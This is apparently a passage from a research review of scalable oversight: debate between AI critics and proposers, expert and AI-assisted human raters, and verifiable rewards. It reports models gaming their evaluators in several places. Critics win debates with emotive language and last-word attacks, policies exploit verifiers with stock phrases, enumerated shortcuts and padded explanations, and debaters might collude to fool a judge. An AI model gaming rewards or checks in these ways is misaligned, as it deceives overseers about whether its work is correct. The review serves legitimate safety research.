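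Wells and colleagues (2026), whose work Kenton and colleagues discuss as concurrent, found more of this behaviour in a similar experiment. The proposed solutions became more accurate during training, and with a weak judge they improved more in debates than without a critic. But the judge became less accurate, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. Critics had learned to condemn every solution in strong, emotive language. In the longer debates, a critic would first call a solution correct and then attack it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

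| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B, or the policy's starting model |
| Problems | Hard enough to leave room for improvement | Easier, with the policy's reasoning cut short to leave room |
| Judge's question | Is the final answer right? | Is the proposed solution valid? |
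| Length of a critique | At most 50 to 150 words | At most 768 tokens, or nearly 600 words |
| Judge's reliability | Stable for much longer than in the baseline | Fell, and fell faster with the weaker judge |

Kenton and colleagues emphasise that their problems were harder and their models more capable. The length limit looks at least as important, because their own critic also dominated when they removed it. The question put to the judge may matter too, since a critic can almost always object that a solution is not a complete proof, whereas a final answer is either right or wrong. The critic having the last word probably does not explain the difference, because it also spoke last in Kenton and colleagues' main experiment. Wells and colleagues presented results from a single random seed, so their comparison between methods is tentative.

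Solutions could improve while the judge got worse because training compares several attempts at the same problem, and it only needs correct attempts to earn more reward than wrong ones. Suppose a harsh critic reduces the judge's acceptance of correct answers from 80% to 30% and of wrong answers from 40% to 10%. The judge now rejects most correct solutions, but it is still 20 percentage points more likely to accept a correct solution than a wrong one. Accuracy can keep rising until the critic is so persuasive that the judge rejects correct and wrong solutions equally often.

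### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

*Debate Update*, BlueDot Narrated's audio version of Beth Barnes's 2020 post on experiments with human debaters, reports that a dishonest debater can often construct an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to find, which makes it hard for a critic to expose. Researchers call this the obfuscated-arguments problem.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) give an example with prime numbers in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. Suppose a number x is the product of two enormous primes and a dishonest debater claims that x is prime. A quick test shows that x isn't prime without revealing its factors, so both debaters know the claim is false. The dishonest debater then splits the numbers from 2 up to the square root of x into ten ranges and says that each range contains no factor of x. Exactly one of these ten statements is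 false, but the opponent can't tell which without factorising x, and nobody knows a fast way to do that on an ordinary computer.

The original theory of debate assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, who could always find the flaw. In the earlier example about counting primes below a million, the opponent could work out which half of the range was miscounted. If the opponent instead has to guess, and the debater splits the chosen range into ten each round, the chance that the chosen range still contains the flaw after six rounds is one in a million.

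Brown-Cohen and colleagues replace the opponent with an estimator that no longer has to find the flaw. The prover splits its claim into parts, and the estimator estimates the probability that each part is true. The prover then chooses a part and labels its estimated probability too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen part until they reach a question that a person can answer. The prover gets a reward only if its label is correct, and the size of the reward depends on how far off the estimator was.

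In the prime example, the estimator can defeat a false argument without finding the flaw. It can answer that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor and give each a 10% chance. The prover cannot identify that range either, so it will usually pick one without a factor. The estimator is off by only ten percentage points on such a range, and by only about one point after another split.

### What the prover-estimator guarantee assumes

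An honest prover is guaranteed to win only if it can answer every part of its argument correctly and the argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts cannot create a large doubt about the whole. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each part has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong.

Suppose two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that most studies do. About a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn that claim, which gives a ρ of 4. In a proof with 100 steps that must all hold, ρ is 100, and a 1% doubt about each step could undermine the conclusion.

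If a true argument is unstable, the estimator can defeat it by assigning slightly low probabilities to many of its parts. The method then rejects a correct answer, which is usually less harmful than accepting a wrong one. An honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover even when the argument is unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving delicate mathematical arguments to computer-checked proofs and using their method for claims that rest on a lot of imperfect evidence.

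The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, not for each one, and it assumes the human's final judgements are correct. The proven bound on the estimator's computation grows more than eightfold with each extra part in a round, so arguments must split into only a few parts at a time. A July 2026 revision corrected the original theorem's definition of stability.

The theorem also gives no method for training a good estimator, only a proof that one exists. The construction in the proof needs the true answers at every step, which the debate is supposed to supply. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried ordinary training with small Llama models on reading questions. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover barely changed. The prover often split claims into parts that had little to do with the original claims.

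Guan and Hou conclude that incentives that work in theory may not be learnable in practice. Their evidence is limited, because the largest model had 8 billion parameters and the prover never learned to argue coherently, let alone to hide errors. They acknowledge that they did not test obfuscation. Kenton et al. and Wells et al. probably did not test it much either, since competition problems have fairly short solutions in which a strong critic can look for the faulty step.

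### Solved, delayed or moved

The first of the three questions for telling whether a problem has been solved or only moved is whether the error shrinks. It did on competition mathematics, where the judge's verdicts matched the truth more closely with a critic than without one, as measured by MCC, which counts both wrong solutions accepted and correct solutions rejected. In Wells and colleagues' experiment, some of the error moved instead. The critic gave the judge reasons to reject wrong solutions but also taught it to reject correct ones.

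The second question is whether the error grows again with further training. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and then held, which is encouraging. But even the normal judge with a critic slowly lost reliability, at about the same rate as the weakened judge did when the generator could give a rebuttal. The critic therefore seems to delay the problem for a long time rather than solve it permanently. In another experiment, they trained a critic on known answers and rewarded it for convincing the judge of the truth. It improved only slowly, while a critic trained only to classify solutions learned to do so fairly well, so knowing the right verdict evidently does not make it easy to persuade this judge.

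Debate does better on the third question, whether the error is easier to detect. Even without an answer key, it is easy to notice a critic that writes in capital letters and wins nearly every debate, but hard to notice a plausible wrong solution. However, a low acceptance rate might also mean that the problems are hard, and a critic could learn subtler tricks than writing in capitals. Training the same model in both roles creates a further risk, because debate gives an accurate signal only if each side tries to win. Kenton and colleagues warn that an already misaligned model might collude with its opponent to fool the judge.

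Debate's reliability also depends partly on its rules. The researchers found that accuracy collapsed without a workable word limit, which they could see because they knew the correct answers. They would have no such check on research plans or essays, the tasks where they most want to use debate. For those tasks, they propose measuring progress with a more powerful AI judge kept out of training. It would catch errors that the training judge misses, but not errors that both miss.

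## Whether expert and AI-assisted raters close the gap

Wen and colleagues' raters had only minutes for each judgement and no AI to help them. They may simply have been hurried or unskilled, which a developer could fix by hiring better raters and giving them more time. To test this, an experimenter would have people with different expertise, time and tools judge the same model outputs from before and after training. If haste was the cause, the rise in the false positive rate should disappear when raters have hours instead of minutes. Wen and colleagues did not vary any of these conditions, and nobody appears to have run the full comparison since. The available studies mostly change one condition at a time, using outputs from models that had not learned to make them convincing.

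### Specialists checking reports in their own fields

*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) measured how accurately specialists check research reports written by AI. The specialists were PhD students in fields such as control theory and public health, each with at least one first-author paper in the area. They wrote the research questions themselves, chose the three reports they felt most confident about, and received full pay only if they passed hidden tests.

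A quarter of the claims were hidden tests. To create false claims, the researchers altered genuine sentences from the reports, copying mistakes they had seen AI systems make, such as citing the wrong source, reversing cause and effect or overgeneralising a finding. This was much easier than checking a claim from scratch, because they only had to confirm that their change had made the sentence wrong. For true claims, they picked narrow statements, such as a single statistic, and confirmed that the cited source supported them. When the researchers later revealed the tests, the specialists agreed with 99.3% of the intended answers, so unfair questions can't explain the result.

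Working alone, the specialists judged 87 of the 143 test claims correctly (60.8%). Rejecting every claim would have scored 84%, since 120 of them were false. The specialists made 56 errors, so their false positive rate was between 27.5% (33 false claims accepted), if they rejected all 23 true claims, and 47%, if they rejected none of the true ones.

Ordinary claims in these reports are true more often, so specialists would probably judge them more accurately. About 27% of the other claims in the test set were unsupported. A specialist who accepted 47% of those and never rejected a true claim would be right 87% of the time. The study had no lay raters for comparison, so it can't show how much expertise helped.

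### Specialists as auditors

Huang and colleagues then had the specialists review evidence from an AI agent instead. The agent searched the literature and checked each claim. If it disagreed with the recorded verdict, it submitted its evidence, and the specialist decided whether to change the verdict. Over three rounds with increasingly capable agents, accuracy on the test items rose from 60.8% to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%.

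The published breakdown of who corrected whom matches the first of these rounds. Converted into numbers of items, it looks like this:

| Specialist alone | Agent | Specialist after the audit | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 64 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 32 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 19 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 16 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 |

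The agent alone was right on 104 items (73%), so the specialists did better than they would have by always deferring to it. In the 63 cases where the specialist and the agent disagreed, the specialist ended up right 81% of the time.

But the specialist and the agent had both made 16 of the 28 remaining errors. The procedure reopens a claim only when an agent disputes the recorded verdict, so a shared error stays until a later agent catches it. The remaining errors are therefore increasingly ones that both people and AI systems find hard to see. Also, no group took a second look without an agent's help, so extra time may account for some of the improvement.

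### Why expert and crowd labels can produce the same ranking

Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, compared expert and crowd judgements in MultiPref, a public collection of 10,461 comparisons between answers from six models. Two crowd workers and two screened experts judged each comparison. The two experts disagreed with each other about half the time, so Jha concentrated on the 2,885 comparisons where the experts agreed with each other and the crowd workers agreed with each other. The two groups gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these and chose opposite winners on 9.2%. However, the six models ranked in the same order whether Jha used the experts' choices or the crowd's.

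Both results can be true because disagreements in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose experts prefer model A to model B in 550 of 1,000 comparisons. If the crowd reverses 92 of those verdicts, 46 in each direction, A still wins 550. In the real data, switching from experts to the crowd typically changed a model's win rate by about two percentage points, and most neighbours in the ranking were further apart than that. Luck played some part, since one pair was only 0.8 points apart. Jha estimates that the same amount of disagreement would change the order of a ten-model ranking 86% of the time.

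Training uses the individual verdicts, so a difference that doesn't show up in the ranking can still affect it. Suppose the crowd slightly favours long answers. If models A and B write long answers equally often, the preference gives neither an advantage in the ranking. But a reward model trained on the crowd's choices will learn to reward length, and the policy will learn to write longer answers. Jha did not train a reward model, so this effect on training is a conjecture.

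These figures don't measure how often the crowd was wrong either, because MultiPref records preferences and has no answer key. Experts disagree with one another on hard items. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that agreement between experts fell from 93% to 60% on texts where AI models also disagreed.

AI judges are not necessarily a substitute for experts. The three that Jha tested agreed with the crowd more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) similarly concludes that its AI judge's assessments were closer to those of people with some knowledge of a report's subject than to those of specialists, although the judge agreed more often with specialists about whether answers were relevant. A developer who reports that an AI judge "agrees with humans" therefore needs to say which humans. Using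 such a judge for RLAIF could reproduce the crowd's preferences even if the developer wanted those of experts.

### Critiques that find flaws and invent them

OpenAI began testing AI help for raters before ChatGPT existed. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked people to find flaws in summaries, some of which contained a flaw that another worker had planted. People had no time limit and were told to take long enough to find nearly everything. Unaided, they found the planted flaw 27% of the time, so lack of time alone doesn't explain why people miss flaws. When they could also see eight critiques written by a model, they found it 45% of the time.

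About the same share of people's criticisms were valid without help (73%) as with it (71%). But people with help made more criticisms, so the number of invalid ones rose from roughly 0.23 to 0.39 per summary.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that writes critiques of code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT, then compared how many CriticGPT and other contractors caught. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and took about 50 minutes per item, but CriticGPT still caught substantially more bugs. McAleese and colleagues thought the reviewers did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and to a lesser extent because they lacked specialised knowledge and some bugs were very hard to spot.

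CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs more often than people did. Contractors who worked with it wrote more thorough reviews than contractors alone, and made fewer false or trivial complaints than CriticGPT alone. However, their reviews were no more thorough than CriticGPT's. The researchers did not train a policy on the improved ratings, and they warn that critic models could introduce new, consistent biases that make RLHF worse.

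### When the assistant is wrong

More recently, researchers have tested whether people can recognise an assistant's mistakes. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had online workers check sentences written by Google's Gemini. An AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual workers. But the workers did better on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, so the researchers tried different ways of helping them with those sentences.

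Showing workers the fact-checker's search results and selected quotations raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when its verdict was right and did not lower accuracy when the verdict was wrong. Adding its reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 86% when the verdict was right, but made workers significantly less accurate when it was wrong. Showing them two opposing AI arguments, as in a short debate, made no detectable difference.

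The workers improved with practice, and in a later round their unaided accuracy across all the sentences was 82.7%. This is some of the best evidence that practised raters make fewer errors, although the researchers did not randomly assign anyone to practise. By then, the quotations no longer helped, and showing workers the fact-checker's full reasoning, verdict and confidence lowered their accuracy. Assistance that helps beginners may therefore need replacing as they improve.

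*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness on a wider range of tasks, including expert-level science questions and detecting deception. On the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident, showing people its two most likely answers raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, roughly the same as the model's own 37.7%. People improved by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the smaller gain was not statistically significant. They tended to settle on the model's first suggestion, even when the second was correct.

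The specialists in *DeepFact* seemed better at resisting bad advice. Of the 23 items they got right and the agent got wrong, they gave up the right answer on only four. Their expertise may explain this, but they had also researched each claim and recorded a verdict before they saw the agent's. Earlier research cited by Jain and colleagues suggests that requiring people to decide first reduces over-reliance on AI. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that AI suggestions influenced crowd workers on a deliberately ambiguous task, but it leaves open whether experts would be less susceptible. A study that gave experts and lay raters the same advice, either before or after they decided, could separate the effect of expertise from the effect of deciding first.

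### Errors that a second model also misses

If one assistant misses an error, a different model might catch it. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. One review by Claude in a new session and one by GPT-5.4 together caught 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by Claude caught 42.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the benefit may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one.

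Both reviewers missed the other 65 errors. If they had missed errors independently, they would have caught about 64% between them, so they tended somewhat to miss the same ones. GPT-5.4 found 58% of factual errors when it could also see the original request, but only 21% of missing functions. False statements are probably easier to notice than omissions.

The 56.7% figure is approximate because Song used a program to match the reviewers' comments to the planted errors and did not check the matches by hand. The program could count a comment as a match if it pointed to the right line but described the wrong problem. It could also miss correct comments in English, because the descriptions of the errors were in Korean. No people took part in the reviews, so the figure does not measure how many errors a human reviewer would have caught with help from both models.

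Some bugs are hard to find without knowing what a program is for. In the small experiments in *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude found all five textbook bugs every time. Detection rates for bugs that required specialist knowledge of the program's purpose ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the bug and the model. In one case, the AI reviewer flagged an unrelated assumption, missed that the program used the wrong interpolation method, and judged the program correct. A human expert might know which method the task required, but these experiments did not test that.

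### What an expert adds to a capable assistant

An expert with a specific suspicion can get much more help from an AI model than someone who only asks whether the work is correct. In *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?* (2026), the economist Toda asked several models to check a proposition in a 1985 paper by the Nobel laureate Jean Tirole. The paper has more than 2,000 citations, but an error in the proposition went unnoticed for about 40 years until Toda and a co-author found it. Every model accepted the proposition at first. When Toda questioned the faulty step, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro recognised the problem, and after several more prompts it produced a counterexample with a complete proof.

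Toda tested only four papers, in May 2026, and newer models may need less guidance. ChatGPT Pro found the error in one of the other papers on the first prompt, though it might have seen a published correction in training. But a rater who just asked about the Tirole paper would have been falsely reassured. The error in that paper also lasted a long time, which shows that experts with unlimited time may all fail to check the right step.

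Assistants can also find problems that experts would not have looked for. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) asked 45 scientists to assess AI reviews of papers in the Nature family of journals. Several were impressed that the AI had examined the papers' code, and one said that a human reviewer "would not open up the raw code". But another could not be sure a criticism was right without reading all the code, and a third checked a criticism with a different AI tool. When an expert checks one AI tool with another, the expert's verdict depends partly on whether the second tool makes the same mistakes as the first.

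### The cost and supply of experts

Building the *DeepFact* benchmark took more than 400 hours of expert work for 944 claims, or about 25 minutes per claim. InstructGPT's reward model was trained on 33,000 prompts, and checking that many items at the same rate would take about 14,000 hours. At the average of $30 an hour that Huang and colleagues paid their recruits, this would cost about $420,000. A large AI company could afford that, even if it had to pay several times as much per hour.

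Finding raters with the right speciality may be harder. In a pilot, Huang and colleagues found that researchers worked more slowly and made more errors on reports only slightly outside their speciality, such as when a specialist in reinforcement learning for language models checked a report on how models retrieve documents. Second reviewers with a slightly different background often deferred to the first, so adding them could increase agreement without improving accuracy. Attention also declined over long sessions. *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), a qualitative study, found that evaluators relied more on fluency and other surface features as tasks became denser.

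AI assistance can save experts time, but somebody has to check its output. In a randomised trial at Meta, described in *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025), reviewers took longer when they could see AI-written fixes because they felt responsible for checking them. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that developers adopted 16.6% of code suggestions from AI agents and 56.5% of those from people. Rejected suggestions aren't necessarily wrong, but considering them still takes time.

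Each round of the *DeepFact* audits took experts less time because there were fewer disagreements to settle. The three rounds together took 34.5% of the experts' total time, and the initial checking took the rest. A developer could save more of that time by sending experts only the items an AI judge is unsure about. Jain and colleagues did this with ordinary workers and reached 91.3% accuracy overall, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. But when Xu and colleagues tried the same approach, accuracy rose by only 0.4 percentage points, partly because the model was often just as confident when it was wrong. On the deception tasks, its confidence did not help predict whether it was right. Experts would therefore rarely see the confident errors that most need their attention.

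### Fewer errors, but a different mix

Expertise and assistance probably both lower the error rate and change which errors get through. Practice reduced errors in Jain and colleagues' study, and AI agents helped specialists correct many of theirs in *DeepFact*. The remaining errors tend to be omissions, errors that take narrow knowledge to catch, or errors that the assistant also misses.

The worked example at the start of the report illustrates what this might mean for training. Its ordinary raters accept 20% of obvious errors and 70% of subtle ones. Suppose experts accept 5% and 45%. Before training, when 70 of 100 wrong answers contain obvious errors and 30 contain subtle ones, the experts' false positive rate is 17%. If training again reverses that mix, their rate rises to 33%. That is much better than the ordinary raters' 55%, but nearly twice the experts' rate before training.

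Expert raters would also change what training rewards. On questions that the policy can't solve, a subtle error would be nine times as likely to be approved as an obvious one, compared with 3.5 times with ordinary raters. But if experts accept 90% of correct answers, a correct answer would be twice as likely to be approved as a subtle error, compared with only slightly more likely with ordinary raters. Better raters would therefore help most on questions that the policy can learn to answer correctly, while on the rest, training could still favour the errors that experts miss.

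## Whether verifiable rewards remove the problem or move it

Even expert raters miss some errors, which training can then reinforce. Verifiable rewards replace the rater with a program, called a verifier, that compares the final answer with a known one or runs the code against unit tests. It usually gives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

### What a program removes

In the usual method, the policy attempts each problem several times and training compares the attempts. Each attempt's score is

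(its reward − the group's average reward)/the group's standard deviation.

If two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each pass scores +1.73 and each failure −0.58. Training then makes attempts like the passes more likely and attempts like the failures less likely.

An exact verifier checks the answer, not the explanation, so a confident tone or an invented quotation doesn't increase the reward, and a critic's argument can't change a correct verdict. That is why Kenton and colleagues could use an answer checker as a rough upper limit for what debate might achieve.

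Few verifiers are exact, though, and different kinds make different mistakes. According to Gupta and Joshi, programs that compare answers mostly err by rejecting correct ones. They reject about 7% to 14% of correct answers in mathematics and 42% to 65% in general science, often because of notation or formatting. Unit tests tend to accept wrong programs because they try only some of the possible inputs. When the verifier is itself a language model, a policy can again earn reward through a crude form of persuasion. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, 94% of a policy's outputs shrank to a stock opening phrase that the AI judge accepted as a correct answer.

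### Why random errors do little damage

Some researchers have found that training survives a surprisingly bad verifier. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) explains this with a single number:

J = share of correct answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted.

If J is above zero, correct answers get more reward than wrong ones on average, and training eliminates the wrong answers. A lower positive J mainly slows this down. At zero the policy learns nothing, and below zero it learns to give wrong answers. The raters in the worked example at the start of the report had a J of 0.45 before training and 0.25 after it, so by this theory their ratings would still have favoured correct answers.

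*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* tested the idea by training Qwen3 8B, an open model, on 374 short Python problems with three unit tests each. With some probability p, the researchers reversed every test result for a whole group of attempts. A reversal turns each attempt's score A into −A, so the average score is

(1 − p) × A + p × (−A) = (1 − 2p) × A.

At p = 20%, 60% of the signal remains, and at 50% none does. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the trained model's result on new problems stayed within one percentage point of the result with a clean verifier. With 30% reversed it stayed within about two points, and with 40% it dropped substantially. These estimates are rough, since the 95% interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Reversing single attempts instead of whole groups did more harm. Reversing 10% of attempts lowered the result by nearly four points,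 though that figure comes from two runs.

The researchers sampled these errors anew each time the policy attempted a problem. A wrong program that earned a reward by luck would probably fail the next time, so the policy had no consistent error to learn to exploit. The researchers note that they did not model persistent blind spots. When they replaced the unit tests with AI judges, whose errors can depend on the answer, the best result fell from 0.900 to 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and to 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge. These were single runs, and the two judges differed in more than size.

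### Why repeatable errors are different

Egashira and colleagues call a verifier's error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct, and systematic if it depends on something else about the answer, such as its format. A policy can learn to trigger a systematic error, as the models that wrote imitation Python code did. In one of their arithmetic experiments, the verifier wrongly accepted answers close to the right number. Within about 50 training steps, it was accepting nearly every wrong answer the policy gave. Almost every attempt then earned the same reward, so training had almost no differences in reward to learn from, and accuracy stalled.

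Researchers usually cannot measure this process exactly, because they have no perfect verifier to compare with the flawed one. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a task that has one. The model had to explain an access-control program's decisions by citing the features, such as the user's role, that led it to allow or block an action. Since there were only 124,416 possible situations, a program could work out exactly which features mattered. The researchers then trained a 4-billion-parameter model against the exact verifier and against several flawed ones.

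| What the verifier rewarded | Verifier's score at the end | True score (0.731 at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| Citing the features that mattered and no others | Same as true score | 0.871 |
| Citing enough features to settle the decision | 0.940 | 0.667 |
| Citing the features that mattered, with no penalty for extra ones | 0.974 | 0.692 |
| Stating the right decision, whatever the reasons | 1.000 | 0.714 |

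Under the second and third verifiers, the policy learned to pad its explanations. In one case it cited eight features when only three had determined the decision. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems persuade people largely by making many claims. These verifiers rewarded the same habit, although they are programs and cannot be impressed. The fourth verifier failed because nearly every attempt stated the right decision, so the policy learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps. Random errors only weakened the learning, and an AI judge did no harm on this task.

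Arunkumar and colleagues could predict which kind of failure would occur by testing each verifier on prepared explanations before training and doing a short trial run. Padding lowered the true score in all ten replication runs, and clearly in seven of them, but the size of the loss varied and they could not explain why.

### Leaky tests that did little harm

These flaws were artificial. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* examined flaws already present in MBPP, a set of Python problems whose tests accept some incorrect programs. The study compared five pairs of training runs, all using the same 1.5-billion-parameter model and the same 250 problems. In each pair, one run rewarded the model for passing the original tests, about three per problem, and the other for passing a separate set averaging 105 per problem. The analysis was preregistered, including the main comparison and the threshold for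 a meaningful loss.

The model trained on the original tests earned 8.37 percentage points more reward, but on 292 new problems it did only 0.20 points worse, and the study could rule out a loss of more than 0.75 points. A developer who watched only the reward would have overestimated the model's ability.

The study then examined all 2,821 programs that had passed the original tests but failed the larger set. About 48% were actually wrong (95% interval 36% to 61%). Most of the others had failed because of defects in the larger set.

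*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* found no sign that the model was learning to exploit the tests. The share of rewarded programs that were false positives did not rise over 400 training steps, nor over 800 steps in two other model families. The untrained models already wrote the same kinds of wrong program. When correct and wrong programs both pass, they earn the same reward, so training does not favor either. In 12% to 14% of the groups with at least one pass, every passing program was a false positive, so only wrong programs were rewarded, but this did not become more common.

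All the models had between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, and larger ones might find more to exploit. The programs were also not judged by people. Wen and colleagues' two-test reward also left correctness almost unchanged, but human reviewers revealed that the wrong programs had become more convincing.

### A logic verifier that models did exploit

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) reports a much less comforting result. In its puzzles, a model receives descriptions of trains, each marked as travelling east or west, and must propose a general rule, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". The verifier tests the rule only on the trains in the puzzle, so a model can pass without finding a general rule by listing the eastbound trains one by one.

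To detect this, the researchers renamed the trains and cars and tested each answer again. A rule about red cars still works after the change, while a list of names fails. They gave each model 1,000 puzzles, including 250 in the hardest group. GPT-5 nano used such shortcuts on 184 of the hardest puzzles, GPT-5 mini at its highest reasoning setting on 59, and the full GPT-5 on one. Models without this kind of training used none. GPT-5 mini also used none at its lowest reasoning setting, so it seems to have used some of its extra reasoning at the highest setting to find shortcuts.

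The comparison between models is suggestive at best. OpenAI has not published how it trained its models, so the researchers had to presume it. Two open models trained on verifiable rewards also took no shortcuts, but a successor to one of them, trained this way for longer, took 13.

The training experiment by Helff and colleagues is better evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model that differed only in the verifier. With the original verifier, the reward and the true score rose together until about step 250. The reward then kept climbing while the true score levelled off, and by step 500 the two were about 3.5 points apart on a ten-point scale. With the second verifier, which also renamed the objects, no gap appeared. Renaming the objects completely fixed this shortcut, but someone had to know about the shortcut to write the fix.

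### When training amplifies an accepted error

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, suggest that the harm a flawed verifier does depends on how many problems share the same accepted wrong answer, which may explain why one of the two verifiers did little harm and the other did a lot. They trained a tiny model, with about 100,000 parameters, on 64 multiplication problems. For each problem, the verifier accepted the correct product and one wrong number. In some runs every problem had its own wrong number, and in others many or all of the problems shared one. The initial false positive rate was the same in every run.

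The model uses the same parameters for every problem, so what it learns on one affects the others. Rewarding a wrong number on one problem makes the model more likely to produce it elsewhere, and rejecting it has the opposite effect. If only one problem in 64 rewards the number, training on the other 63 makes the model less likely to produce it.

Before training, 12.8% of rewarded answers were wrong. When each wrong number earned a reward on only one problem, that rate fell to 2.5% and accuracy reached 97%. When a single wrong number earned a reward on all 64 problems, the rate averaged 16% and accuracy reached only 84%. Those runs varied widely, with one ending at 56% and half ending below the starting rate. With larger training steps, all ten runs amplified the shared error, by 60 percentage points on average. When the researchers gave each problem its own parameters, it made almost no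 difference whether the problems shared a wrong number.

Li and colleagues hypothesize that this is why earlier studies disagree, and it fits the two cases well. A wrong Python program usually passes the tests for only one problem, while listing the trains works on every puzzle. The magic words in Egashira and colleagues' experiments also worked everywhere.

If the same holds for human raters, training would be more likely to amplify a general weakness, such as giving extra credit for length or confidence whatever the question, than a specific one, such as overlooking a particular bug in a particular program. Nobody has tested this with people, and a 100,000-parameter model is a weak basis for it, but it would explain why style comes up so often in experiments on approval.

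### A verifier cannot reveal its own mistakes

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that developers cannot detect these errors from the training records alone. They compare two situations with the same verifier, one in which every accepted answer is right and one in which a third of them are wrong. The verifier gives the same rewards in both, so training runs the same way and leaves the same records. No analysis of those records can distinguish the two situations, and collecting more verdicts from the same verifier doesn't help.

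Reward can therefore rise while correctness falls. Suppose the verifier accepts 60% of answers and 10% of those are wrong, so 54% of all answers are correct. If training raises acceptance to 80% but 40% of the accepted answers are wrong, only 48% of all answers are correct.

Outside information can distinguish accepted answers that are correct from those that are wrong. Moya and colleagues call this an audit, in which a person or system that knows the truth checks a sample of the accepted answers. In their experiment with a language model, reward rose while correctness fell, and a correction based on audits reversed the decline.

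The proof assumes that the developer knows nothing about correctness except the verdicts. In practice, developers can read outputs and notice that a list of trains is not a rule. But reading outputs is a kind of audit, and it works only if the reader recognises the error.

Audits may also need to be frequent. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, according to Gupta and Joshi, using a perfect verifier on every tenth step was enough to turn a plateau into a delay. Preventing collapse required using it on every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the trigger. Other remedies bring back the kind of evaluator that the checking program replaced. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) notes that earlier attempts to stop models gaming checkable instructions added a reward model trained on preferences, or an AI that judged whether the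 response did what the user meant.

### Changes that pass the tests but not the review

Even accurate tests can miss much of what people want. To measure this, researchers asked four active maintainers of three open-source Python projects to review 296 AI-written changes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming tasks. The changes came from five models released between 2024 and late 2025. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each change without knowing who or what had written it.

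Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so the researchers also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved 68%. Even after allowing for this, they would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. On average, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower when judged by maintainers than by the tests. Some changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, but others failed to fix the problem or broke code elsewhere.

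The researchers caution that the agents could not revise their single attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally respond to the reviewer's comments. They do not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable changes, and they think better prompting could fix many of the faults. Some evidence suggested that the models were improving more slowly by the maintainers' standard, but it mostly disappeared when the researchers looked only at the leading model of each period.

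The study concerns evaluation and did not train any model on the tests, but a policy rewarded for passing them would get full reward for many changes that a maintainer would send back, and would have no incentive to do better. Stricter tests do not always solve this problem. OpenAI points out that tests from real projects can reject valid solutions, because programmers wrote them to confirm one particular change, not to define every acceptable solution.

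### Equal on benchmarks, unequal at work

The research group Epoch AI compared models on its own everyday work, including graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the work by hand, to the standard they expect of colleagues. They explain that they did this because benchmarks often cover only what is easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models to do well on them.

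*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in the November round met that standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of Epoch's index of many benchmarks, but Astra averaged 65% on the work tasks, 17 points behind Fable. On research tasks, the models tended to settle for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the main findings.

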